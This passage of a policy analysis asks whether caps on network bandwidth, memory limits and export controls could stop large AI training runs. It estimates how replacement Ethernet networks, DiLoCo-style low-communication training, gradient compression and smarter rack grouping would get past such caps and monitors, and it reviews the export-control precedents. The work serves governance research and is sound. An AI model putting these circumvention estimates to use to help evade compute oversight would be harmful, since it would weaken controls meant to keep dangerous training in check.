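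*RailX* (2025) extends this idea by connecting the rails through circuit switches, which Google also uses. The paper estimates that connecting 200,000 chips at 1.8 TB/s each would cost about $1.3 billion, or $6,500 per chip. Per unit of all-reduce speed, that is less than a tenth of the cost of a conventional network. This design has not been built either.

DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer cluster, by contrast, was a working system, with 10,000 NVIDIA A100 chips of the kind that plugs into an ordinary PCIe slot. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) compares it with the DGX-A100, NVIDIA's own server, in which NVLink connects all eight chips. The paper reports 80% of the DGX's performance at less than 60% of its power and about half the construction cost.

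At 80% of the speed and 60% of the power, the same work takes 25% more chip-hours but 25% less electricity. DeepSeek also wrote its own software for exchanging gradients and its own file system, and designed the network so that traffic from the two would not collide.

The two systems differ in much more than the network between servers. The PCIe version of the A100 has a lower power limit than the DGX version, so it computes more slowly under a heavy load. Part of the missing 20% is due to this slower chip. An owner of DGX servers who replaced only the scale-out network would keep the faster chips and NVLink, but would miss most of the savings, which came from buying cheaper servers.

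### Huawei's clusters

China's domestic clusters are a test of what a state could do without American equipment. In 2025, Huawei's researchers reported an MFU of about 50% when training Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 of the company's Ascend chips. They reported an MFU of 30% for Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 chips.

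The first figure is higher than Meta's 41% on 16,384 H100s, but slower chips can reach a high MFU more easily. Huawei's results also reflect different chips, links and software all at once, so they can't be converted into extra chip-hours for an NVIDIA cluster. Huawei reported the figures itself, but they are evidence that a Chinese network can keep thousands of Chinese chips reasonably busy. That matters for a limit aimed at China, but it does not help an owner who wants to keep using NVIDIA chips.

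### Ordinary network cards and software

The cheapest substitute would be ordinary network cards without RDMA. The main processor would handle every transfer using TCP, the protocol behind most internet traffic. Gangidi and colleagues point out that this adds delay and takes up processor time. Avesani and colleagues warn that the software can become a bottleneck at hundreds of gigabits per second. Even a version of RDMA that runs over TCP is uncommon in large training clusters.

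*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) explains that IBM switched Vela, a training cluster in its Ethernet-based cloud, from TCP to RoCE in 2023 because it expected to process more text per day. IBM first had to set up congestion control and work out the settings on a similar cluster in a research lab.

Software can do more than IBM's choice suggests. *An Extensible Software Transport Layer for GPU Networking* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes UCCL, a system that leaves the data transfer to the network card but lets the server's processor choose the paths and control congestion. One processor core could manage 400 Gb/s in one direction. On four rented Amazon servers with 32 A100s in total, UCCL made exchanges between chips up to 3.3 times as fast as Amazon's standard method did. Two AI applications ran up to 1.4 times as fast with UCCL, which means Amazon's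 method needed up to 40% more chip-hours for the same work.

The result is encouraging for an owner with mediocre network cards, but it comes from only four servers, far fewer than a large cluster has. UCCL's best results also used cards that could write directly into the chips' memory. For cards that can't, UCCL has a version in which the processor reassembles the data and then copies it to the chip.

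A rough calculation suggests that even this slower route could be fast enough for an ordinary model. In the worked example, each chip needs 16 to 25 Gb/s, so a server with eight chips needs at most 200 Gb/s. Google's Snap, an older software system that Zhou and colleagues cite, handled 80 Gb/s per processor core, and AI servers often have about a hundred cores. The calculation leaves out the overhead of copying data and the delays from congestion. Without a test on thousands of chips, the calculation is only a reason not to dismiss the option.

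### The losses compared

The table applies each percentage to the 26-million-chip-hour run. It leaves out the MLPerf entries and Huawei's clusters because their results don't separate the network's effect from other factors.

| Network | Tested on | Compared with | Extra chip-hours | On the example run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's tuned RoCE | up to 16,384 H100s | InfiniBand at the same speed | none, according to Meta | none |
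| Microsoft's MRC Ethernet | 8,192 GB200s | a network with no delay | 1.6% | 0.4 million |
| Rail-only | calculation only | a full network | none, or 9–13% with experts | up to 3.3 million |
| Fire-Flyer | 10,000 A100s | DGX-A100 servers | 25% | 6.6 million |
| Amazon's standard method | 32 A100s | UCCL on the same servers | up to 40% | up to 10.5 million |
| Meta's early RoCE, worst cases | ranking and other smaller jobs | the same network with even traffic | over 40% | over 11 million |

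None of these networks slows training by anything close to the factor of one hundred that Scher and Thiergart want from a limit. Even the worst would stretch a 67-day run to only a little over three months. The extra month might matter to a company in a close race with competitors, but a state that wanted the model badly enough would probably accept it.

### Costs other than speed

The owner would lose some speed with the new network, but could lose more computing time while installing it. While 16,384 chips stand idle, the owner loses about 393,000 chip-hours a day, or 1.5% of the example run. A month without a working network would waste 11.8 million chip-hours, more than most of the losses in the table. The owner could avoid part of this loss by installing the new network while the old one was still running, but inspectors would then have more time to notice it.

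Engineering a network takes longer the first time. Meta went through four arrangements of one network over several years, and some of its problems were hard to trace. In one case, a new version of the switch software increased delays without affecting any of the measurements Meta was watching. In another, switches dropped packets because of a mistaken assumption about the size of a memory buffer, but only when a firmware update, an uneven job and faster chips coincided. A company without experienced network engineers could spend months on such faults.

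Much of that knowledge is now public. OpenAI and its partners have released the MRC specification for anyone to use. Meta (2026) has published another protocol, MetaRoCE, for "AI workloads on commodity Ethernet", with reference software and tests that manufacturers can use to check their products. Later owners will not have to repeat all of the early work, but they will still need network cards that support one of these protocols, or time to tune ordinary RoCE.

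Mixing old and new cards can also slow a network. Zhou and colleagues cite a finding by the Chinese company Alibaba that bandwidth fell by a factor of 2 to 33 when cards of different makes or generations communicated. An owner who could not get all the replacement equipment from one supplier might therefore end up with a network far slower than its slowest card.

**Network failures** have caused a modest loss of training time so far. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions. Switches and cables caused 35 of them, and network cards caused another 7. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so if the network interruptions were about as long as the others, they took up less than 1% of the run. A poorly built substitute network might fail five times as often, which would take up to about 5%.

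MRC further reduces the training time lost to network faults. Before OpenAI used it, a broken link between a network card and its switch would end the job, which then had to restart from a saved copy. On the 50,000-chip run, a faulty optical module interrupted four such links several times within a minute. Training slowed by about a quarter for that minute and then recovered. Faults between switches, which happened several times a minute on some runs, had no measurable effect. A failure of the optical module on the network card can still stop a job.

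**Equipment and power** needs depend on what the owner already has. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, Araujo and colleagues calculate that splitting each card's connection among several parallel networks takes three fifths as many switches and two thirds as many optical modules as a conventional three-layer design. A company building a new cluster could therefore save money by choosing Ethernet. A company replacing a governed network would have to buy a second one, at roughly $2,900 to $6,200 per chip by AMD's figures, and would get little for the old one.

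A slower network also raises electricity costs, because chips use almost as much power waiting for data as they do computing. In the tests by Fernandez and colleagues, the same amount of training took about 50% more energy on 2,048 chips than on 128. Fire-Flyer avoided this increase only because its chips and servers used less power to begin with.

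## Can training methods that communicate less make up for a slow network?

An owner who can't replace a slow or capped network can change the training method. Low-communication methods let each group of chips train alone for many steps before sharing a compressed record of what changed. By 2026, developers had used such methods to train models of up to 72 billion parameters over internet connections, which are far slower than data center networks.

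These methods can therefore make up for almost any slow replacement network. A deliberate cap is harder to overcome, and whether they can overcome it depends on how low the cap is and whether a full copy of the model fits inside one pod.

### How DiLoCo works

Most of these methods build on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. DiLoCo divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own full copy of the model. All copies start out identical, and training then repeats the following round:

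1. Each learner trains its copy on its own share of the text for H steps, without contacting the others.
2. Each learner subtracts its new parameters from the ones it had at the start of the round. The result is a list with one number per parameter, like a gradient.
3. The learners average these differences. A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, uses the average to calculate the parameters from which every learner starts the next round.

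In symbols, with M learners:

difference for learner m: Δₘ = θ(start) − θₘ(after H steps)

outer update: θ(new) = OuterOpt(θ(start), average of Δ₁ … Δ_M)

Suppose one parameter starts the round at 1.00, and two learners move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The decreases are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Subtracting that average from 1.00 gives 0.92, the same result as averaging the two learners' values. DiLoCo's outer optimizer adds momentum, so it moves the parameter further if recent rounds also pushed it down. Momentum produced much better models than plain averaging.

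Each exchange is as large as an ordinary exchange of gradients but happens only once every H steps. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, reported that eight learners performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. H cannot be raised indefinitely, because the learners' copies of the model drift apart while they train alone, and the average of very different copies may be a poor model.

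### Spreading out the traffic

DiLoCo lowers the total traffic but still sends it in bursts. If the Llama 3.1 405B run from the earlier sections exchanged its 812 GB every 24 steps, the network would be idle for two and a half minutes and then have to carry all the data at once while the chips waited.

Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different times. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by researchers at Google, uses 24 fragments and exchanges each one every 24 steps, so the learners send one fragment at every step. In the Llama example, that would be 34 GB every 6.2 seconds. The learners keep computing while a fragment is in transit and apply the result two steps later. The average traffic stays the same, but the network no longer needs to handle bursts.

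Google's version also lets learners continue without waiting for one another. A central program combines fragments from the learners that are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, 88% of the computing time was useful with eight learners, compared with 58% for ordinary training, even though ordinary training could continue without the failed chips. Developers of very large clusters therefore have a commercial reason to improve these methods, whether or not anyone limits their networks.

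### Compressing each exchange

The learners can also send less in each exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that outside participants trained over the internet, each using at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. After every 30 steps, each participant divided its differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent was rounded to 2 bits, with another 12 bits to record its position.

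A block then takes 896 bits instead of the 131,072 it would take at 32 bits per number, a 146-fold reduction. Compared with the 16-bit gradients in the Llama example, the reduction is 73-fold. Combined with exchanging only once every 30 steps, this reduces traffic about 2,200-fold.

Each participant stored the part it didn't send, 98% of the numbers, and added most of it to its differences in the next round, a technique called error feedback. A parameter that needs many small changes in the same direction eventually builds up a difference large enough to send.

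Lidin and colleagues report that each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. They give connection speeds of at most 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads. At those speeds, communication would take much longer than 70 seconds, because a compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB, and downloading 19 of them at 500 Mb/s would take about ten minutes. The times do fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would be eight times as fast. If the stated speeds are correct, the chips would have been busy only about 60% of the time.

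### Splitting one model across slow links

DiLoCo requires every learner to hold the whole model in memory. Pipeline methods need less memory per machine because each machine holds only some of the layers. SWARM (2023) sent each piece of work through available machines that held the right layers, so if one failed, the work was rerouted and the run continued. SWARM trained a model with about a billion parameters over connections slower than 200 Mb/s.

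Pipeline traffic is harder to reduce than DiLoCo's. Activations have to cross every boundary between machines for every token, and gradients have to come back, so the machines can't wait 30 or 500 steps between exchanges. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) calculates that in a model with 8.6 billion parameters, a text of 4,096 tokens produces 671 megabits at each boundary. Sending that much data at 200 Mb/s would take more than three seconds.

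Agora builds the compression into the model. Activations normally consist of 5,120 numbers per token. Agora restricts the layers so that their outputs lie along a much smaller set of directions, which every machine knows in advance. Each machine sends only the position along those directions, and the next machine reconstructs the activations exactly. This cuts traffic about a hundredfold. The restricted model has fewer parameters to train, but tests on models of about a billion parameters found no harm to training.

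Several machines hold copies of the same layers, and these copies also have to stay similar. Agora averages a small random share of their parameters at a time, for example 5%, while training continues. An average can arrive up to five steps late, so each machine applies it as a correction and keeps the progress it has made in the meantime.

In 2026, the company Pluralis used Agora to train Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Contributors connected 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards, and machines left the run 607 times. The run processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a central H100 cluster, so it needed about 59% more computing power to process the same amount. The system worked reliably at 200 Mb/s, but exchanges failed more often at 100 and 50 Mb/s.

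### How good are the resulting models?

Google has published the most careful comparisons of DiLoCo with ordinary training. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) fitted formulas to smaller DiLoCo runs and used them to predict results for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. As predicted, DiLoCo reached a lower loss (prediction error) than ordinary training on the same amount of text, with less than a hundredth of the communication.

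In Google's 2026 tests, a model of 5 billion parameters averaged 69.8 on text tasks with eight learners and 70.1 with ordinary training. On image tasks, it scored 58.8 with eight learners and 58.7 with ordinary training. A mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 billion active parameters scored 67.9 on text, compared with 68.4 with ordinary training. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, and matched the quality of training in a single data center with 236 times less bandwidth.

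The table lists the main public runs. The computing totals are six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Connection | Operations | Against an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | internet | 6 × 10²² | no matched run |
| Psyche Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | no matched run |
| Google's 5B model (2026) | 5 billion | 1 trillion | not stated | 3 × 10²² | equal within half a point |
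| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 500 Mb/s down, 110 Mb/s up, as stated | 4.8 × 10²³ | no matched run |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 200 Mb/s | 2.6 × 10²² | loss within a small margin |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on almost twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 70B scored 84.3%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and better training data since then could have made up for losses caused by the method. The result is good evidence that low-communication training works at this size, but it is little help in estimating how much computing the method wastes.

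Earlier runs did worse in the same evaluation. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on MMLU. Consilience scored 24.2%, about what guessing would give with four options per question. Consilience used a different method, which exchanges compressed data after every step, and Lidin and colleagues do not explain its low score.

### The distance from the frontier

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) identifies Covenant-72B as the largest published training run based on DiLoCo as of May 2026. Llama 3.1 405B took about 80 times as much computing. GPT-5 took nearly 140 times as much, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which Rahman quotes. GPT-5 came out in 2025, so the gap to the newest models is probably wider.

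A closer comparison is Marin 535B-A23B, an open mixture-of-experts model from a university-led project that began at Stanford. It has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (Huxiu, 2026) reports a plan to train it in about three months on 11 racks of 72 NVIDIA chips. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) confirms that the run finished on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens. With fewer than 800 chips on a normal fast network, the run used more than five times as much computing as Covenant-72B.

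The gap exists partly because small companies organized the internet runs and relied on chips that others contributed. Covenant-72B had at most 20 participants at a time, or about 160 chips if each had the minimum of eight. A developer with thousands of chips and a fast network has had no reason to train a flagship model this way. A legal limit could change that, but nobody has yet shown that the methods work with as many groups as a frontier run would need. Dividing the Llama run's 16,384 chips into pods of 128 would give 128 groups, whereas Google's main tests used eight.

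### Rahman's simulation

Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a simulator to estimate what happens beyond the published experiments. It multiplies the computing a run performs by several efficiency factors. The factor for waiting H steps between exchanges is:

1 − α × log₁₀(H)

For a model of 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so waiting 50 steps wastes about 9% of the computing. Compression as strong as Covenant's wastes about 1%. The largest loss usually comes from averaging many learners that have drifted in different directions, which wastes between 10% and 85%, depending on model size and the number of learners.

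A small site also has only enough memory for a small model, so a developer with many small sites ends up training that model on far more text than is efficient. In the larger scenarios, this inefficiency cuts useful computing to a third or less of what remains after the other losses.

The simulated developer uses sites with at most the computing power of 16 H100s and ordinary internet connections. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, about a quarter of Llama 3.1's total, the hardware costs about three times as much at 100 Mb/s as in one data center. Compared with 100 Mb/s, a 1 Gb/s connection cuts the cost by more than half, while a 10 Mb/s connection multiplies it by about 90. So the simulation gives little reason to think a moderately slow connection would be much of an obstacle, but it suggests that a very low cap on bandwidth could be effective. At 10 Mb/s, each chip still has about 80 times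 the bandwidth that Scher and Thiergart's cap would allow.

Rahman nevertheless considers bandwidth caps a weak countermeasure against hidden sites, because their owners could order a faster internet connection. The objection is weaker for a declared data center, where inspectors could check the connections.

The large-scale numbers are very uncertain. Rahman fitted the efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 learners, then extrapolated them to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many learners. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) uses the same simulator and says that the overhead at frontier scale is unknown. In its results, memory and bandwidth matter much only when there are many sites, each site has little memory, and the links are slow. Pods under a strict cap would meet at least two of those conditions.

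### A small test against a limit

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested DiLoCo on their two servers, each with two A100s. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on both servers, which exchanged results only every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB.

The steady stream of 2 GB/s disappeared, but the monitor still detected the run because each exchange caused a spike of 150 to 200 MB/s, far above the alarm threshold of 1 MB/s. Streaming would flatten these spikes, but if the run took about as long as the ordinary one, its average traffic would still have been around 20 MB/s, which is also above the threshold.

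Sarbakysh and Moskvin also conclude that an enforced limit of 1 MB/s would keep training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. At that speed, 10 TB would take 116 days to transfer. The DiLoCo run's 100 GB would take 28 hours, compared with roughly an hour and a half for the whole ordinary run without a limit. The limit would therefore make the DiLoCo run about 20 times as long, which is a serious obstacle but well short of the hundredfold slowdown the limit's designers want.

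The test used a basic version of DiLoCo without compression. Covenant's compression would have reduced the 100 GB to around 1 GB, which can cross a 1 MB/s link in less than half an hour. The cap might then have had no effect on the length of the run. But two A100s compute slowly, and a pod of 128 newer chips would finish its 500 steps much sooner and need a faster connection to keep up. The experiment confirms that a monitor can detect simple DiLoCo, but it doesn't show whether a cap would stop the best current methods in a large cluster.

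Sarbakysh and Moskvin list other weaknesses. A cap can't show which model a pod is serving. An owner could also exchange much less data by using LoRA, a method that trains only a small fraction of a model's parameters. They didn't test LoRA or reinforcement learning. They remain optimistic about the cap, but their assessment isn't independent, because Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the 1 Mb/s proposal, supervised the project.

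### Current methods under the two caps

Scher and Thiergart set their cap of 1 Mb/s per pod low enough that the cap alone would stop training. Lucid Computing allows a thousand times as much bandwidth, to leave room for images, and also relies on small pods and random routing.

The table applies the published methods to the Llama example to show the effect of each choice. It assumes that communication overlaps perfectly with computing and that each pod sends its update once per exchange.

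| Training method | Rate each pod needs | Slowdown at 1 Mb/s | Slowdown at 1 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data-parallel training | 1,050 Gb/s | 1,050,000 times | 1,050 times |
| DiLoCo, exchange every 30 steps | 35 Gb/s | 35,000 times | 35 times |
| The same with Covenant's compression | 480 Mb/s | 480 times | none |
| Scher and Thiergart's assumed future method | 105 Mb/s | 105 times | none |
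| Covenant's compression, exchange every 500 steps | 29 Mb/s | 29 times | none |

The best method demonstrated on a large model would still run 480 times slower under the 1 Mb/s cap. The last row combines two savings reported separately. Lidin and colleagues warn that longer gaps between exchanges lower the model's quality, so the combination might not work well. If it did, it would exceed the 10,000-fold improvement that Scher and Thiergart allowed for, and their cap would no longer slow training a hundredfold.

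Under the 1 Gb/s cap, ordinary training would be impractical, but compressed DiLoCo might not slow down. The true slowdown could be higher, because each Covenant participant downloaded every other participant's update. With 20 pods, incoming traffic would be 19 times the rate in the table, and the cap would slow Covenant's method about ninefold, which is still far from prohibitive.

### Lucid's memory limit

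Lucid, which published its design in August 2026, gives the example of an owner who wants to train a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times as many as the model its pods serve. At 8 bytes per parameter, training would take at least 480 TB of memory. One rack has 13.5 TB of fast memory, or 30.5 TB including slower memory, so a single copy of the model would need at least 16 racks. DiLoCo doesn't reduce traffic inside a copy, so the owner would have to send activations from rack to rack as SWARM does, through the cap and the random router.

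Lucid estimates the minimum slowdown with this formula:

slowdown = T × 2(S − 1) × b / (f × β)

T is the number of tokens per second that a rack could process without restrictions, here 12,000. S is the number of racks that together hold one copy, here 16. Each token crosses the 15 boundaries between them twice, once as activations and once as gradients. b is the amount of data per crossing, 8,192 bytes after fourfold compression. f is the fraction of racks that hold the layers a message needs, 1/16, so on average the router delivers one message in 16 to a rack that can use it. β is the cap, 125 MB/s.

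The result is about 370, which Lucid rounds down to 350. An unrestricted run on 40 trillion tokens would take 440 racks about three months. A run requiring 370 times the work would take 10,000 racks about four years.

Lucid develops verification systems of this kind, so it has a stake in the result. The arithmetic in its untested, AI-generated estimate is correct. Most of the assumptions, such as perfect overlap and no failures, favor the owner, but the compression assumption does not. Lucid allows for fourfold compression of activations and considers eightfold compression unproven at frontier scale, although Avraham and colleagues had reported roughly hundredfold compression a month earlier.

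With hundredfold compression, the formula gives a slowdown of about 15 times instead of 370, and 10,000 racks could finish the run in about two months. Lucid's example is about 7,000 times larger than Pluralis-8B, and the technique may fail at that size or damage the model. Still, 350 is not a safe minimum, because the result depends heavily on the compression ratio, which research is improving.

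If the owner could choose which racks share a router, it could group racks with the same layers so that random delivery no longer wasted messages. Lucid estimates that the slowdown could then fall to about 25. It recommends that auditors assign the racks at random and reshuffle them regularly.

### Models that fit in one pod

Lucid estimates that training takes about 6 to 10 times as much memory per parameter as serving, so a pod with enough memory to serve a large model also has enough to train a smaller one.

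Marin is an example of how large that smaller model can be. In *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, Wojdyla (2026) calculates that Marin's parameters, gradients and optimizer data take up almost 8 TiB, or about 8.6 TB, at 16 bytes per parameter. Lucid's rack has 13.5 TB of fast memory, so one rack could probably hold all of this plus the activations and other working data. Repeating the three-month run on a single rack would take nearly three years, but the owner could put a full copy of the model in each of 11 racks and use DiLoCo.

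Lucid says the cap and the router would still prevent efficient training across several pods. That looks too optimistic for DiLoCo, because every rack would hold the same model, so an update would be useful wherever the router sent it. Marin's steps took about 20 seconds, so 30 of them would take ten minutes. With Covenant's compression, each rack would need about two minutes to send its update through the cap and 20 minutes to receive the other ten updates. The run might take up to three times as long, rather than hundreds of times as long. Nobody has tested this compression on a mixture-of-experts model of Marin's size, so the estimate could be too low.

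A regulator could respond by requiring smaller pods, but these could no longer serve the largest models. It could also lower the bandwidth cap. At 1 Mb/s, sending one compressed update would take about 33 hours, but the pods could not handle images. Rahman's simulation likewise suggests that memory deserves as much attention as bandwidth, and Rahman recommends that governments register hardware by memory as well as computing power.

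### When most of the work is generation

Developers spend a growing share of their computing on generating text instead of training on it directly. They use existing models to write synthetic training data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training then reinforces the successful attempts. In both cases, generating the text is the same kind of work as serving users, so it needs little bandwidth between pods, and a cap doesn't affect it.

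How much this weakens a cap depends on what share of a project's computing the cap still slows. If a tenth of the computing were training and the cap slowed only that part 100 times, the project would take about 11 times as long. If training made up a hundredth, the project would take about twice as long. The cap would not slow training inside one pod, and Lucid leaves fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within a pod out of its estimates.

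The memory limit partly answers this objection. Generated data can improve a model, but a new model still has to fit in memory while it trains. A model many times larger than a pod can hold would have to be split across pods, and the cap would apply at every boundary between them. Small pods with a low cap could therefore delay much larger models while doing little to stop a developer from improving the ones it already has.

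## What happened when earlier rules targeted the links between computers?

Two American export controls are the closest precedents for a limit on cluster size in switches. In the 1990s, the US restricted sales of supercomputers while researchers were learning to build comparable machines from ordinary computers. In October 2022, it restricted exports of AI chips based partly on how fast they could exchange data, and NVIDIA soon sold versions with slower connections. Both controls became much less effective within a few years, but not because anyone had replaced a switch.

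### Supercomputers built from ordinary parts

Supercomputers were once fairly easy to control because few companies made them and few customers could afford one. A Cray-2 cost between $12 million and $17 million in 1985, according to Bader's *Linux and High-Performance Computing* (2026). Exporters needed a licence for machines above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). As ordinary processors improved, that speed stopped being exceptional. In September 1993, the Clinton administration raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS.

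*Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, found that the US could no longer effectively control exports of some computer systems. According to a 1998 summary by the GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, they argued that controls below about 7,000 MTOPS would cost government and industry too much, become less and less effective, and damage the credibility of the whole export control system. The study became much of the basis for the policy changes that President Clinton announced in October 1995.

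Researchers were meanwhile connecting ordinary computers into clusters. In 1998, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory built Avalon by joining 70 off-the-shelf machines with 100 Mb/s Ethernet for about $150,000. It ranked 315th among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Avalon worked well on problems that split into largely independent parts, but its slow network limited its performance on problems that needed constant communication between processors, where a purpose-built machine still had advantages.

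Goodman and Wolcott returned to the subject with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They argued that a control is effective only if some important national security problems need fast computers, countries of concern are able to work on those problems, and the computers have features that make them controllable. They found it increasingly difficult to identify applications that strongly met all three conditions, and judged hardware controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past." When the Commerce Department announced the study, it highlighted the finding that the technology was "evolving at an astounding rate."

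The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer. US export rules were narrower than that definition. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the speed formula adopted that year was aimed at special-order machines, such as vector computers and proprietary clusters. The formula does not add up processors that communicate only over a local area network. Even for the machines it covers, the threshold has risen from 0.75 "weighted teraflops" to 70, a 93-fold increase.

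This history supports the earlier finding that general-purpose network equipment can replace specialized products. But the builders of 1990s clusters could buy processors as freely as network equipment. Few companies make AI chips, so a government may still be able to control the chips when it can't control the switches. The 1990s rules also didn't provide for inspectors to check whether someone had joined ordinary computers together, so they are weak evidence about a limit that inspectors enforce inside a known data center.

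### An export control on connecting equipment

US export law also has an entry, classification number ECCN 4A003.g, for equipment that joins computers together. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the entry covers equipment "specially designed" to combine the performance of computers through external connections that carry more than 2 GB/s in one direction per link.

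The entry has broad exemptions. It leaves out passive equipment, which would include plain copper cables, and internal connections such as backplanes and buses. It also leaves out "communication channel controllers" and "network access controllers", and the second term appears to cover ordinary network cards.

The entry was still in force when the US amended its export rules in November 2026, and the announced amendments concern AI chips and data centers. The control exists for national security reasons, so exports to China need a licence. Exporters can ship to many other countries under a standing exception called GBS. A weaker entry, 4A994.j, covers connecting equipment faster than 80 MB/s, but only under anti-terrorism controls, which affect far fewer countries. Avalon's Ethernet links carried 12.5 MB/s, which is below even that threshold.

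4A003.g is the existing rule closest to a control on AI switches, but it would make a poor limit on cluster size. It applies to exports, so an American company can buy the same equipment at home without a licence, and it doesn't restrict what a foreign buyer then connects. The entry also sets no limit on the number of links or computers, so a buyer could use several slower links side by side.

The 2 GB/s (16 Gb/s) threshold is low by current standards, since one 800 Gb/s switch port carries 50 times as much, but it is still too high to prevent large training runs. 16 Gb/s is also the best-case threshold in the Llama 3.1 405B example, so links just slow enough to avoid the control could carry all the gradients without delaying that run.

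The words "specially designed" fit a switch developed specifically for supercomputers well, but they apply less clearly to an Ethernet switch made for data centers of every kind. The regulations also require exporters to check equipment with local network functions against a separate telecommunications category. Because Ethernet now carries most AI cluster traffic, a definition based on a product's purpose may miss much of the networking equipment those clusters use.

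### The 2022 limit on a chip's connections

On October 7, 2022, the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Exporting a chip required a licence if it met two thresholds. The first was a computing speed of at least 4,800, measured in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s with other chips, counting both directions across all connections except those to memory.

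Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, a manufacturer could avoid it by lowering either number. NVIDIA lowered the data rate. About a month after the rule, it announced the A800, a version of the A100 with NVLink cut from 600 to 400 GB/s. The H800 followed in 2023, with NVLink cut from the H100's 900 GB/s to 400. Including its PCIe connection, the H800's total was 528 GB/s, which was below the limit. For AI work, both chips computed as fast as the originals.

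This limit was in the chip, so a buyer who replaced every switch in the cluster would still have had chips whose NVLink ports ran at 400 GB/s. In that respect, the rule was harder to get around than the proposals for existing hardware would be.

The rule was much looser in other respects. It slowed the links between chips but did not cap how many chips a buyer could connect. It also left the scale-out network almost untouched, because the H800 could use the same 400 Gb/s network cards as the H100. The 600 GB/s threshold allowed about 300 GB/s in each direction, roughly 300 million times each chip's share of Scher and Thiergart's proposed cap. Experience with the H800 therefore doesn't show whether engineers could work around a cap that low.

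### How DeepSeek adapted to the H800

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, in 256 servers of eight chips each. Each chip could send 200 GB/s to the others in its server over NVLink, and 50 GB/s to other servers through its InfiniBand card. NVLink was four times as fast as the network between servers, whereas on an H100 it would have been nine times as fast.

In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, the company describes several ways in which it fitted the model and the training software to these speeds:

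- It avoided tensor parallelism during training, because that method depends most on fast links inside the server.
- It placed the 256 experts of each layer in eight groups, one per server, and allowed each token to use experts on at most four servers. A token crossed InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then passed it to the right chips.
- It sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved that part of the traffic compared with the usual 16 bits.
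- It scheduled the work so that the chips could compute on one portion of text while exchanging data for another.

DeepSeek still assigned up to 20 of each H800's 132 processing units to moving data. If all 20 could have computed instead, training V3 might have taken about 15% less time, saving around 420,000 of the roughly 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported. The slower NVLink probably caused only part of that loss, because H100s would also have needed some of their processing units to exchange data between servers. The estimate leaves out any loss from doing without tensor parallelism.

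DeepSeek's engineers had to write communication code at a very low level and design the model around the network. A less skilled team might have lost much more. But part of this work dealt with the InfiniBand network, which the export rule had not slowed. The restriction on experts, for example, would also have reduced traffic between H100 servers. DeepSeek did not train the same model on both chips, so its results can't isolate the effect of the export rule.

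DeepSeek published its method and released the main communication software in early 2025, so later developers can copy much of the work, as they can with the Ethernet protocols.

### Why the criterion disappeared

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the limit on the data rate between chips. The new rule relied on computing speed and "performance density", which is computing speed divided by the area of the chip. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that the agency described the changes as closing loopholes.

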